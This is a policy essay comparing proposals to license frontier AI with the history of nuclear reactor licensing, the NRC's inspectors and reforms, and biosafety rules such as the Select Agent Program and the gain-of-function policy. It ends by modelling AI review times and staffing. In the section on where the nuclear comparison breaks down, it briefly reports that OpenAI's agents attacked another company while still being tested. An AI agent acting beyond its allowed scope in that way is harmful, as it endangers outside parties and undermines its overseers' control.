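|---|---|
| One administrator instead of five commissioners | Carter kept the commission and gave its chairman more power |
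| A head from outside the agency | Carter promised one; Nunzio Palladino, an engineering dean, became chairman in 1981 under President Reagan |
| A permanent oversight committee | Carter announced an advisory committee to follow the reforms |
| Freedom for the safeguards committee to choose which applications to review | The law still requires the committee to report on new reactors |
| One hearing for both construction and operation, where plans are complete enough | The NRC introduced a combined licence in 1989 |

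The White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* left policy, rulemaking and individual cases to the full commission, while the chairman ran the staff and could act alone in an emergency. Carter (1980) argued that commissioners with no administrative work could concentrate on deliberating. The commission objected that the changes would worsen its organisation and cause friction and distrust. Its acting chairman presented this view in *Statement of John F. Ahearne*, though he personally disagreed with some of the commission's positions. Carter then amended the plan to give the commissioners more say over senior appointments.

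In 2011 four members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, two from each party, complained to the White House about Chairman Gregory Jaczko, who had used his emergency powers after the Fukushima disaster in Japan. The House Oversight Committee (2011), then under Republican control, objected that Congress had never meant one person to regulate nuclear power.

Two months later the commissioners voted four to one to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Jaczko voted no because he wanted a binding commitment to safety changes prompted by Fukushima. If Congress had adopted the Kemeny Commission's plan for a single head and put Jaczko in charge, he alone would have decided. Whether that would have been better depends on whether he was right about the reactors, but the choice between one head and five clearly affects what an agency decides as well as how fast it decides.

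### How a reactor gets its licence today

A company can still follow the two-step process from 1954, or it can apply for a combined licence to build and operate. A manufacturer can also ask the NRC to certify a standard design, so that later buyers don't have to argue about the same design again.

The applicant usually meets the staff informally before filing. It submits a safety analysis and an environmental report, which together can run to thousands of pages. The staff check that the application is complete, put it on an official timetable and begin their technical review. During the review, they send the applicant questions and check its calculations. They write up their conclusions in a safety evaluation.

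At this stage, the safeguards committee reads the application and the staff's draft evaluation, questions the company and the staff in meetings that are mostly open to the public, and sends the commissioners a letter of advice. Opponents of the plant can challenge the application before a panel of judges. The commissioners must hold a hearing on a construction permit or combined licence even if nobody objects, and then they vote. While the company builds the plant, inspectors check that it matches what the NRC approved.

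The time this takes varies a good deal:

| Design | What the NRC approved | Application | Decision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse AP1000 | Standard design | March 2002 | January 2006 | 3 years 10 months |
| GE Hitachi ESBWR | Standard design | August 2005 | October 2014 | 9 years 2 months |
| NuScale 50-megawatt module | Standard design | December 2016 | January 2023 | 6 years 1 month |
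| TerraPower Natrium, in Wyoming | Construction permit | March 2024 | March 2026 | 2 years |

The last row is not quite comparable, because TerraPower will need a separate operating licence. Only part of the six years in the NuScale row went to technical work. The NRC's staff finished their safety evaluation in August 2020, and the agency then spent more than two years turning the result into a formal rule. An agency for AI could avoid that kind of delay by approving models through individual orders.

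### Whether licensing stifled the industry

The case against the NRC is that its licensing holds back new reactors and favours established companies and designs. Vogtle's third reactor, which entered service in 2023, is generally counted as the first in the country to go from application to commercial operation entirely under the NRC, which was then 48 years old. NuScale said it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work getting its first design approved. A company with a new design has to find that money before it sells anything.

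The timing of the collapse suggests other causes. American demand for electricity grew by about 7 per cent a year before the 1973 oil crisis, but by less than 3 per cent a year over the next twelve years. Utilities had ordered far more power stations than they now needed. Interest rates also rose steeply, which was ruinous for plants that took a decade to build. Utilities eventually cancelled more than 100 reactors, and the cancellations began before Three Mile Island.

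Construction costs were the other large problem. Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues examined five decades of American data in 2020 and found that later plants of a standard design tended to cost more than the first, even though experience should have made them cheaper. More than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from factors outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which is meant to keep radiation in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase. Some of the supervision exists to satisfy inspectors, but regulation was probably not the only cause of the higher costs.

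The NRC took just under four years to license Vogtle's two new reactors, and construction took another eleven to twelve years. The project cost about $35 billion, against an early estimate of about $14 billion. The NRC was partly responsible. For example, it added a rule on aircraft crashes that forced Westinghouse to redesign part of the AP1000, the reactor model used at Vogtle. But the builders also started work with incomplete plans and received faulty components. New reactors in France and Finland had similar overruns under different regulators.

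Approval doesn't guarantee customers either. Nobody has built an ESBWR. NuScale's first planned power station, in Idaho, was cancelled in 2023, ten months after the NRC certified the design. The expected price of its electricity had risen from $58 to $89 a megawatt-hour.

Critics have a better argument about safety. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, including the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. If licensing kept even a few reactors from replacing coal plants, it may have caused more deaths than it prevented. Nobody would have blamed the NRC for those deaths, because nobody traces a case of lung disease to a reactor that a utility decided not to build. An AI agency would have the same bias toward caution, since the victims of a reckless approval would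 be easier to identify than the people a delayed model might have helped.

Supporters of licensing can reply that strict regulation is partly responsible for nuclear power's low death rate. Regulation also did not stop existing plants from working well. American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their potential output in 1980 and have produced around 90 per cent since the early 2000s.

On this evidence, licensing raised the cost of nuclear power and probably discouraged new designs, but falling demand, expensive credit and poor construction did more to end the boom. Licensing delays could matter more for AI, because a two-year review is a small part of a fifteen-year nuclear project but would take up most of an AI model's life.

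### The hole at Davis-Besse

Other critics accuse the NRC of being too lenient. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick held back the pressurised water.

The NRC knew in 2001 that tubes passing through the lids of such reactors could crack and leak, and it asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until its next refuelling shutdown in the spring. The NRC's staff drafted an order to close the plant, then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had made this decision largely to limit the cost to FirstEnergy.

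An agency can take nine years over a new reactor design and still be lenient with a working plant that has a suspected leak. Delaying a proposed reactor does the regulator little harm because it has no customers yet, whereas closing a working plant takes away people's electricity and puts jobs at risk. A licensing agency for AI would have the same incentives. It might examine a new model thoroughly and then hesitate to recall one that millions of people use at work. A law could counter this by stating in advance which findings require a suspension.

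### The reforms of 2024 and 2025

Congress and the White House have recently pushed the NRC to decide faster. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, cut the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for reviews. It also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not "unnecessarily limit" the benefits of nuclear energy. The act set a 25-month limit for final decisions on certain new reactors that use an already licensed design on an existing nuclear site.

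President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to rule on applications for new reactors within 18 months and on applications to keep existing ones running within a year. The NRC also had to finish a complete revision of its regulations by November 2026. A companion order directed the Department of Energy to approve some pilot reactors itself, which partly reversed Congress's 1974 decision to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion.

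The order also cut the safeguards committee's work to the legal minimum and directed it to focus on issues that are "unique, novel and noteworthy", according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. The Kemeny Commission had also wanted the committee to stop reviewing every application, but it wanted to let the committee choose its own cases and to give the members new legal rights and more staff. The 2025 order reduced the workload without adding any of these powers.

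Opponents of the NRC have used the 1979 report just as selectively. An opinion article in City Journal cites it to argue for abolishing the NRC and creating a regulator suited to a nuclear revival. The Kemeny Commission did want to replace the NRC, but with an agency that would put safety first and favour a safety improvement unless its cost clearly outweighed the benefit.

In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman, without giving a legal cause. The Supreme Court's removal ruling a year later made such dismissals very hard to challenge. Commissioners who know they can be fired may still reach honest decisions, but an 18-month deadline puts more pressure on people the president can replace.

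The clearest result so far is the construction permit for TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming. The NRC's staff finished their safety evaluation in December 2025, well ahead of the original schedule, and the commissioners approved the permit in March 2026. The reforms can explain only part of this speed, because TerraPower applied before either reform existed and had spent years discussing the design with the staff. The permit shows that the NRC can work faster, but nobody can tell whether it worked as carefully until the reactor has run for some years.

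### Inspectors who stay at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects nuclear plants as well as licensing them. It began placing resident inspectors at plants in the late 1970s, and after the Three Mile Island accident President Carter told it to speed up its plan to have one at every reactor site. Most sites now have at least two. They are government employees who work full time at the plant, and they can stay at one site for at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

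The company that runs a nuclear plant has to give inspectors office space and immediate access to the plant. It may not warn its staff that an inspector has arrived. Inspectors watch the control room, check repairs and read the plant's own reports of faults. They cannot normally shut a reactor down themselves, but they can call on officials who can.

Some researchers want something similar for AI. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes that Congress prohibit companies from training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power unless they submit to supervision. Officials would receive regular reports, ask for more information when something worried them, interview employees and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might mostly spread good safety practices from one company to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release,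 require changes to the model or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence.

Supervision would cover what companies do with models on their own premises, unlike the bills that regulate only release. Baird's proposal to embed independent reviewers in AI companies has a similar purpose, but reviewers without legal powers would have to persuade someone else to act.

AI supervisors might not need to live near the companies they watch. A nuclear inspector can see rust or hear a pump failing, while most evidence about an AI model consists of computer records that officials could read from anywhere. But sending those records outside the company creates more chances for theft, and Wills warns that supervisors would become a target for hackers. It may be safer for officials to read the most sensitive material at the company.

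Stationing a large team of supervisors at each of a handful of AI companies would cost very little compared with training a frontier model. Knowing what to look for is harder. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had resident inspectors throughout the years in which acid was dissolving its reactor lid, but they did not grasp what the rust-coloured deposits at the plant meant. Supervisors at an AI company could sit beside the engineers every day and miss an equally important sign, particularly if the company's own staff had missed it.

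### Where the comparison breaks down

The best reason to compare AI with nuclear power is that training a frontier model needs large, expensive and visible equipment. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a regulator could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies in the world. The supply of AI chips is more concentrated than that of nuclear equipment. Each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. Governments could therefore deny chips to a developer that refused supervision.

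Belfield accepts that the argument would weaken if developers found ways to train powerful models with much less computing power, or to spread the work over many small sites. The first has already happened to some extent, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. Chips also give a regulator less control than nuclear fuel does. A reactor needs new fuel every year or two, whereas a company that owns its chips can use them to train one model after another.

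A nuclear plant's licence covers one reactor at one site, and the NRC can order the operator to shut it down for breaking the rules. An AI model, unlike a reactor, can be copied as a file. The company that owns it can run thousands of copies at once, and anyone who steals the weights can run more. Training is easy to detect because it needs expensive equipment, but running the finished model doesn't need that equipment, so a regulator who watches only the large data centres would miss copies running elsewhere.

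The two-step licence also doesn't fit AI well. The AEC could leave safety questions open during construction because a reactor without fuel cannot melt down. A model has no such harmless stage, because it gains abilities during training. OpenAI's agents attacked another company while they were still being tested. An AI regulator that postponed hard questions until the second licence, as the AEC did, might not address them until after an accident.

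AI models also change more often than nuclear plants. The NRC sensibly lets nuclear operators change a plant without prior approval if the change would cause no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident. AI developers would welcome a similar rule for updates, but it would be hard to apply. Nuclear engineers can often calculate how a new valve affects the risk of an accident, while nobody can yet do that reliably for an extra month of training. The builders of the Vogtle nuclear plant needed well over 100 amendments to its detailed licence during construction, and a detailed licence for an AI model would probably need that many in its first year.

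Belfield proposes that developers eventually submit a safety case, a structured argument that a training run is acceptably safe, as nuclear operators do for their plants. Such a case is much easier to write when the science is settled. Reactor science was not settled when the AEC issued its first permits, and the agency relied on "competent judgment". The safeguards committee did not propose the first numerical safety goals until 1980, and the NRC adopted a policy on them only in 1986. But most American reactors kept using the same basic design over those thirty years, so experience with one plant helped engineers judge the next. AI developers may replace their methods several times before a regulator learns as much about any one of them.

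## Expert committees and legal licences in biological research

Like the first reactor engineers, biologists had to write safety rules before they understood the danger. In the early 1970s they learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest work. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to set up an advisory committee.

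In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how research on recombinant DNA could resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, using sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside them. They kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda, which probably helped them finish in four days.

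### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after the Asilomar conference ended. Nearly all its original members were scientists. In 1978, after complaints that researchers were regulating themselves, the government enlarged it to 25 members and added people from law, ethics and public health.

The committee drafted guidelines, which the NIH issued in June 1976. They prohibited a few experiments and assigned each of the others to one of four levels of containment. The committee only advised the NIH's director, but a scientist who broke the rules could lose NIH funding. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's permission, and the NIH withdrew part of his funding.

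The guidelines were binding only as a condition of NIH funding, and they still apply only to institutions that the agency supports (NIH, 2026). Companies that took no NIH money could ignore them. Some, including Eli Lilly, which wanted to make insulin in bacteria, submitted their plans anyway, perhaps hoping to avoid stricter rules.

In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered more than a dozen bills to cover recombinant DNA research in private laboratories, including one from Senator Edward Kennedy that would have created a regulatory commission for the whole field. None became law. Britain took a middle course in 1978. Without setting up a full licensing system, it legally required every laboratory, public or private, to notify the authorities of this research, and an expert group advised on the precautions.

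The American bills failed partly because the evidence changed. In June 1977 scientists at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not turn into an epidemic germ. Kennedy dropped his bill that September. The NIH then relaxed the guidelines in steps and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

The committee moved on to gene therapy and helped to open the field by reviewing the first trials in public. But the law also required the FDA to approve each trial, and as the agency's staff gained experience, the committee's review added less. In 1997 the NIH took away the committee's power to approve trials, which left that decision to the FDA. In 2019 the NIH ended the committee's remaining reviews of individual trials, renamed it and gave it a broader job advising on new technologies.

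The guidelines remained in effect after the committee ended. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them, after nearly 50 years, with a policy covering all biological hazards. Each institution would have to submit a written assurance about its safety procedures, which the NIH would approve for four years at a time. This would be close to licensing institutions, but it would still apply only to those that took NIH money.

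### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its results to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin sent its results to *Nature*. The NIH had helped fund both projects.

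That autumn the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether the journals should publish the papers. Founded in 2004, the board is a standing panel on research that terrorists or hostile states could misuse. It has up to 25 voting members, from fields including microbiology, law enforcement and scientific publishing, and takes up questions at the government's request, according to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*. Nobody had consulted the board before the experiments, so the viruses already existed when it read the papers.

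The board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. It had never given such advice before. In 2005 it had supported publishing the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus.

The government announced the advice on December 20, 2011. Ten days later, NIH director Francis Collins, Anthony Fauci and another senior colleague defended the research in the Washington Post under the headline "A flu risk worth taking". In *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Wain-Hobson complained that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits before the work began, and that other virologists could hardly speak freely once the heads of the NIH had taken a side. He campaigns for stricter controls, but the conflict of interest he describes was real, because the NIH paid for the experiments, defended them in public and ran the board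 that was judging them.

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to suspend such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In February the World Health Organization convened 22 people, many of them flu specialists. The group favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

The board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised papers. Fouchier's new version made clearer that his ferrets did not die when they caught the virus through the air. The government had also failed to find a practical, lawful way to share the missing details with only the scientists and health officials who needed them. The board voted 18 to 0 to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's, complained that the officials who planned the meeting had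 chosen an agenda and speakers likely to produce that result.

An expert panel should change its mind when it gets better evidence, and the facts about the ferrets were better evidence. But the lack of a secure way to share the details had no bearing on how dangerous the papers were.

The health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, accepted the new advice in April. *Nature* published its paper in May and *Science* published its own in June. The editors had waited voluntarily. Her approval was not a licence, because the government had no ordinary legal power to stop a journal from printing unclassified research.

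The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript abroad, under European rules on technology with military uses. He objected but applied, and received the licence in late April. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds. The licence hardly delayed the paper, but Dutch officials could have refused to grant it, whereas the American board could only ask the editors to withhold material.

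### The Select Agent Program

Some biological work in the United States requires legal permission. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by mail. Prosecutors had to charge him with fraud because possessing the bacteria was not a crime. Congress began to control transfers of the most dangerous agents in 1996. In 2002, after letters containing anthrax killed five people, it extended the controls to possession and use.

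The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department run the resulting Federal Select Agent Program. A laboratory may not hold any of roughly 60 listed bacteria, viruses and toxins until officials approve its registration, which makes the registration a licence. The FBI checks everyone who will have access against criminal, immigration and terrorism records. Inspectors visit before the first registration and again at renewal, which is due at least every three years. Anyone who knowingly keeps a listed agent without registering can go to prison for up to five years.

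The law applies no matter who pays for the research. The programme is small, with about 230 registered organisations in recent years, so its staff can get to know most of them.

Even so, the programme has missed serious failures. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that Dugway Proving Ground, a registered army site in Utah, had spent about a decade sending out live anthrax that its staff believed they had killed. Nearly 200 laboratories had received it, directly or from another laboratory. Nobody fell ill. The GAO reported in 2017 that the programme had not formally checked whether its inspections focused on the most dangerous activities. The GAO also found that the programme was not fully independent, because the CDC and the Agriculture Department ran registered laboratories of their own. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict between running a technology and regulating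 it.

A list lets scientists look up an agent and know whether the law applies, which makes it fair to imprison someone for ignoring that law. But a list of organisms doesn't cover new ways of making or changing them. Lingenfelter (2026) points out in *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook* that a familiar organism can acquire an unfamiliar property. In 2017, a Canadian team funded by a drug company announced that it had built the horsepox virus from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. The American list included smallpox but not its close relative horsepox, and it did not control the skill needed to assemble a virus like smallpox.

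Officials can add to the list, and in 2021 they added certain laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS and Covid viruses. The programme also requires special approval for a few kinds of experiment, such as making a listed agent resistant to a useful drug. These measures help, but they cover only dangers that officials have already thought of.

A computing threshold for AI works much like a list, with the same certainty for companies and the same kind of gaps.

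### From a funding pause to a funding ban

After the bird flu dispute, the government shifted its focus from dangerous organisms to dangerous experiments. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, often so that scientists can learn which natural changes would make it a threat. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments that might make the flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause halted 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them.

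NIH staff had to decide which projects the pause covered. In 2016 an internal committee considered a proposal for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. According to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, the members discussed whether the proposal needed stricter scrutiny, then relied on assumptions and allowed it to proceed. The group that obtained the emails campaigns against such research, but an informal discussion among the funder's own staff was a weak check whatever they concluded.

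The biosecurity board recommended a more formal system in May 2016, and the government adopted one in 2017 and lifted the pause. If the NIH wanted to fund a project that it "reasonably anticipated" would create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen, it had to refer the project to a review group in the health department. By early 2023 that group had examined three projects. It saw only what the NIH sent it, so the low number could mean that few risky proposals existed or that some were never referred. The GAO found that nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated" clearly enough for funders and researchers to apply it consistently.

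In 2024 the Biden administration wrote a broader policy to replace three earlier sets of guidance, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and required a new policy within 120 days. According to a notice quoted by the University of Maine, the NIH told universities it would end support for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest.

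The new policy took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, prohibits federal funding for work that is likely to produce any of seven results and could seriously harm society. These results include making an agent deadlier, helping it spread or resist treatment, letting it infect new species, and reviving an extinct agent. The ban would probably have covered Fouchier's and Kawaoka's experiments and the reconstruction of the 1918 virus.

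Work that might produce forbidden results must go to a single national panel of officials and outside experts. The researcher and a committee at the researcher's institution first assess the risks and benefits and plan how to avoid those results. The panel then has 90 days, where practicable, to advise the funding agency, which makes the decision. Each year the panel can also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared their work harmless. These audits correct a flaw in the 2017 system by letting the panel look for risky projects that nobody referred. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

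The policy replaces lists of pathogens with a judgement about risk, and many scientists dislike how vague that is. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall believes it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, quotes both. It also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology says the country should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

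Wain-Hobson welcomed the policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* he argued that no list could cover everything biologists might do, so somebody would have to judge the doubtful cases. He is right about lists, but a rule that depends on judgement needs a panel that can explain its decisions consistently. The policy required officials to set up the panel within 90 days. One passage gave agencies 120 days to write their guidance and another gave them 180, so researchers could not be sure whether to expect it by mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. Until the guidance and the panel were both in place, the 2025 suspension continued.

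### Who escapes the rules

According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research by American organisations would take a new statute. The policy only encourages laboratories without federal funding to follow equivalent procedures. In mid-November, the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described controls on privately funded research as something for a working group to explore.

The government's newest biological rule, on suppliers of synthetic DNA, has the same gap. On November 5, 2026, the White House required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified companies. These companies must screen orders for dangerous sequences, using software tested by NIST, and check who their customers are. Laboratory machines that print DNA must block any job that approved software has not cleared. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA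 screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a company that sells only to private customers does not have to do any of this. Large American suppliers have endorsed a law for the whole market, because without one, firms that screen compete with firms that save money by not screening.

| Rule | Scientist with federal funding | Company with no federal funding |
|---|---|---|
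| NIH guidelines of 1976 | Must comply if the institution takes NIH money | May comply voluntarily |
| Select Agent Program | Must register to hold a listed agent | Must register to hold a listed agent |
| Review system of 2017 | Needed a review if the NIH referred the project | Not covered |
| Gain-of-function policy of 2026 | May not do prohibited work with federal money; doubtful projects need a review | Encouraged to follow similar procedures |
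| DNA screening policy of 2026 | Must buy from certified suppliers | May buy from anyone |

Of the five, only the Select Agent Program covers everyone, because only it rests on a law regulating the activity itself. Bills in both chambers of Congress would close the gap in DNA synthesis screening in the same way. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the challenges, along with keeping the rules up to date as the technology changes. Industry support makes a bill easier to pass, but it also gives the suppliers influence over what counts as adequate screening.

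### What carries over to AI

People who favour an expert commission for AI can point to Asilomar. Biologists acted before anyone was hurt, wrote national rules within about 16 months and relaxed them as they learned more. If Congress had passed Kennedy's bill in early 1977, a new regulatory commission might have spent years enforcing precautions that scientists already thought excessive. Supporters of licensing can cite the bird flu papers, which reached the board only after the experiments were over, and a review system that handled three projects in about five years. They can also point out that, half a century after Asilomar, rules without a statute still do not cover private laboratories.

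Licensing supporters have the stronger argument here, because the early committee was never purely advisory in practice. The NIH turned the committee's advice into conditions on grants, which few academic biologists could work without. Where officials lacked that financial pressure, as with the journals in 2012, they depended on voluntary cooperation.

Frontier AI companies get their money from investors and customers. Five years without federal research grants could close a university department, but it would hardly affect OpenAI or Google. Losing government contracts would not stop a company from releasing a model either. An American AI commission with the powers of the old DNA committee would therefore have much less influence than the committee did, unless Congress gave its advice legal force.

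AI would be easier to license than pathogen research in one respect, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, while hundreds of institutions work with dangerous pathogens, often in ordinary-looking laboratories. But a model's weights are a file, which is harder to control than a physical sample. Releasing weights openly is more like publishing the bird flu papers, since nobody could have recalled the methods once the journals had printed them.

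The 2026 gain-of-function policy mostly does not regulate AI. It allows scientists to design new biological agents on a computer, unless the work involves a country or organisation of concern. The policy applies once a federally funded project plans to make such an agent. A company whose model helped a customer design a dangerous virus would not break the policy. A White House group is to monitor how AI and biology are combining.

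Like the reactor regulators, the DNA committee dealt with a technology that changed little, but an AI commission could not count on such stability. Biologists kept using the same weakened strain of *E. coli*, so the reassuring results of 1977 still applied years later.

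## Speed: whether either body can keep pace with the technology

Speed can mean how quickly a body can be set up, decide a case, or change its rules. Critics who call government too slow for AI tend to conflate the three, but a body can be fast at one and slow at another. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took only three months to set up, and later spent nine years on a single reactor design. A study commission can report within a year, but it decides no cases, so its record is poor evidence of how fast a panel with real power would work.

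### Setting up the body

Congress can create an agency quickly, particularly after a disaster.

| Agency | Law signed | Opened or took over its main job | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | October 1972 | May 1973 | 7 months |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | October 1974 | January 1975 | 3 months |
| Transportation Security Administration | November 2001 | February 2002 | 3 months |
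| Department of Homeland Security | November 2002 | March 2003 | 3 months |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | July 2010 | July 2011 | 12 months |

The fastest of these agencies started with existing staff or could train new staff quickly. The NRC kept the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff, and the Department of Homeland Security combined 22 existing agencies and offices. The Transportation Security Administration hired tens of thousands of airport screeners in its first year, but it could train a screener in a few weeks.

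The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is probably a better guide to what an AI agency would face, because Congress gave it new powers that much of the industry opposed. Senators blocked the confirmation of a director, and the bureau could not use its new powers over payday lenders and other companies outside banking until President Obama appointed one without their consent in January 2012. Its main mortgage rule took effect in January 2014, three and a half years after the law passed.

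The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary choose the under secretary, avoiding a confirmation fight. But the new office would have to write three sets of rules at once, each within 180 days. Rep. Trahan's office says these would cover the minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, licensing evaluators, and the criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a plan is significant. If officials allowed 60 days for public comment, they would have 120 left to hire staff, draft the rules, read the objections and revise the text.

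Agencies often miss such deadlines. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that created the consumer bureau, set hundreds. By July 2013 regulators had missed about 60 per cent of the deadlines that had come due, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Congress could save time by giving the power to an office that already tests models, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That office would still need rules before it could refuse anyone permission.

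### Reviewing a model

Under the main proposals, reviewing a model before its release would take 21, 30 or 45 days. Those periods can be compared with how long a model usually stays the most capable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 tests into a single index of capability. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models in turn led the index, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A 30-day review would last about 60 per cent as long as that, and a 45-day review more than 90 per cent.

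Those figures overstate the harm of a review. If every developer has to wait 45 days, the leading model and the one that overtakes it both reach customers 45 days later, so the leader still leads for seven weeks. A developer loses out only if a rival gets through the review faster or avoids it, for example by releasing from abroad. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the estimated score, however small, as a change of leader, and acknowledges that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant gains.

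The delay would also keep customers on older models for longer. Since September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a 30-day wait would put customers about 1.2 points behind, and a 45-day wait about 1.7. Both gaps are smaller than the margin of error on GPT-5.5's score, which is almost ten points wide. A two-year review like the one for TerraPower's reactor would put them 28 points behind, roughly the difference between the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in November 2024 and its GPT-5.4 Pro of March 2026.

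A review of a few weeks therefore seems tolerable, though it may leave some software flaws unrepaired for longer, because models that are good at finding flaws help defenders as well as attackers. Letting infrastructure companies test the model during the review, as Senator Warner proposes, would reduce that risk.

### A queue of models

All of this assumes that officials start work on the day a model arrives. Whether they can depends on how many models arrive and how many people are free to test them. The following assumptions are only illustrative:

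- Five developers submit models, and each releases six new ones a year.
- Ten reviewers spend 20 working days on each new model. That comes to 200 reviewer-days and just fits into a 30-day review period.
- Each reviewer can spend 200 days a year on reviews, after leave, training and other work.
- Each developer also updates its models every two weeks.

Six new models a year is a moderate guess. Epoch AI's table includes at least nine that Anthropic released between August 2025 and June 2026, and at least 17 that OpenAI released in the nine months from August 2025. The OpenAI count includes small, specialised and premium versions, some of which would probably fall below a licensing threshold.

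| What needs a review | Reviews a year | Reviewer-days | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models only | 30 | 6,000 | 30 |
| New models, and a quarter-length review of each update | 160 | 12,500 | 63 |
| New models, and a full review of each update | 160 | 32,000 | 160 |

How updates are treated matters more than anything else in the table. Reviewing every update in full would take more than five times as many people as reviewing only new models. The FRONTIER Act's rule on which changes count as substantial is therefore one of its most important, even though the bill would not require a review before release. A licensing agency would need a similar rule from its first day.

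The table also understates the number of reviewers needed, because developers don't space their releases evenly. In April 2026, Meta released a model on the 8th, Anthropic on the 16th and xAI on the 17th, and OpenAI released two on the 23rd. Suppose each model had been submitted on its release date to an agency with 30 reviewers in three teams, all free on April 8. Reviews of the first three models would have started immediately. OpenAI's first model would have waited until May 6 for a team and received its result on June 3, 41 days after submission. Its second would have waited until May 14 and received its result on June 11, after 49 days. The agency would have missed a 30-day limit for both OpenAI models and a 45-day limit for the second.

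With 50 reviewers in five teams, the agency could have started on all five models at once. The teams would be busy for only about 60 per cent of the year. The agency would need that slack to keep up when several developers release models at once, though a budget committee might consider it wasteful. If each reviewer cost $500,000 a year including overheads, 50 would cost $25 million, half the sum in the 2024 Senate bill. That is a small amount by the industry's standards, so the agency would have more trouble finding staff than money.

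### What deadlines do to a review

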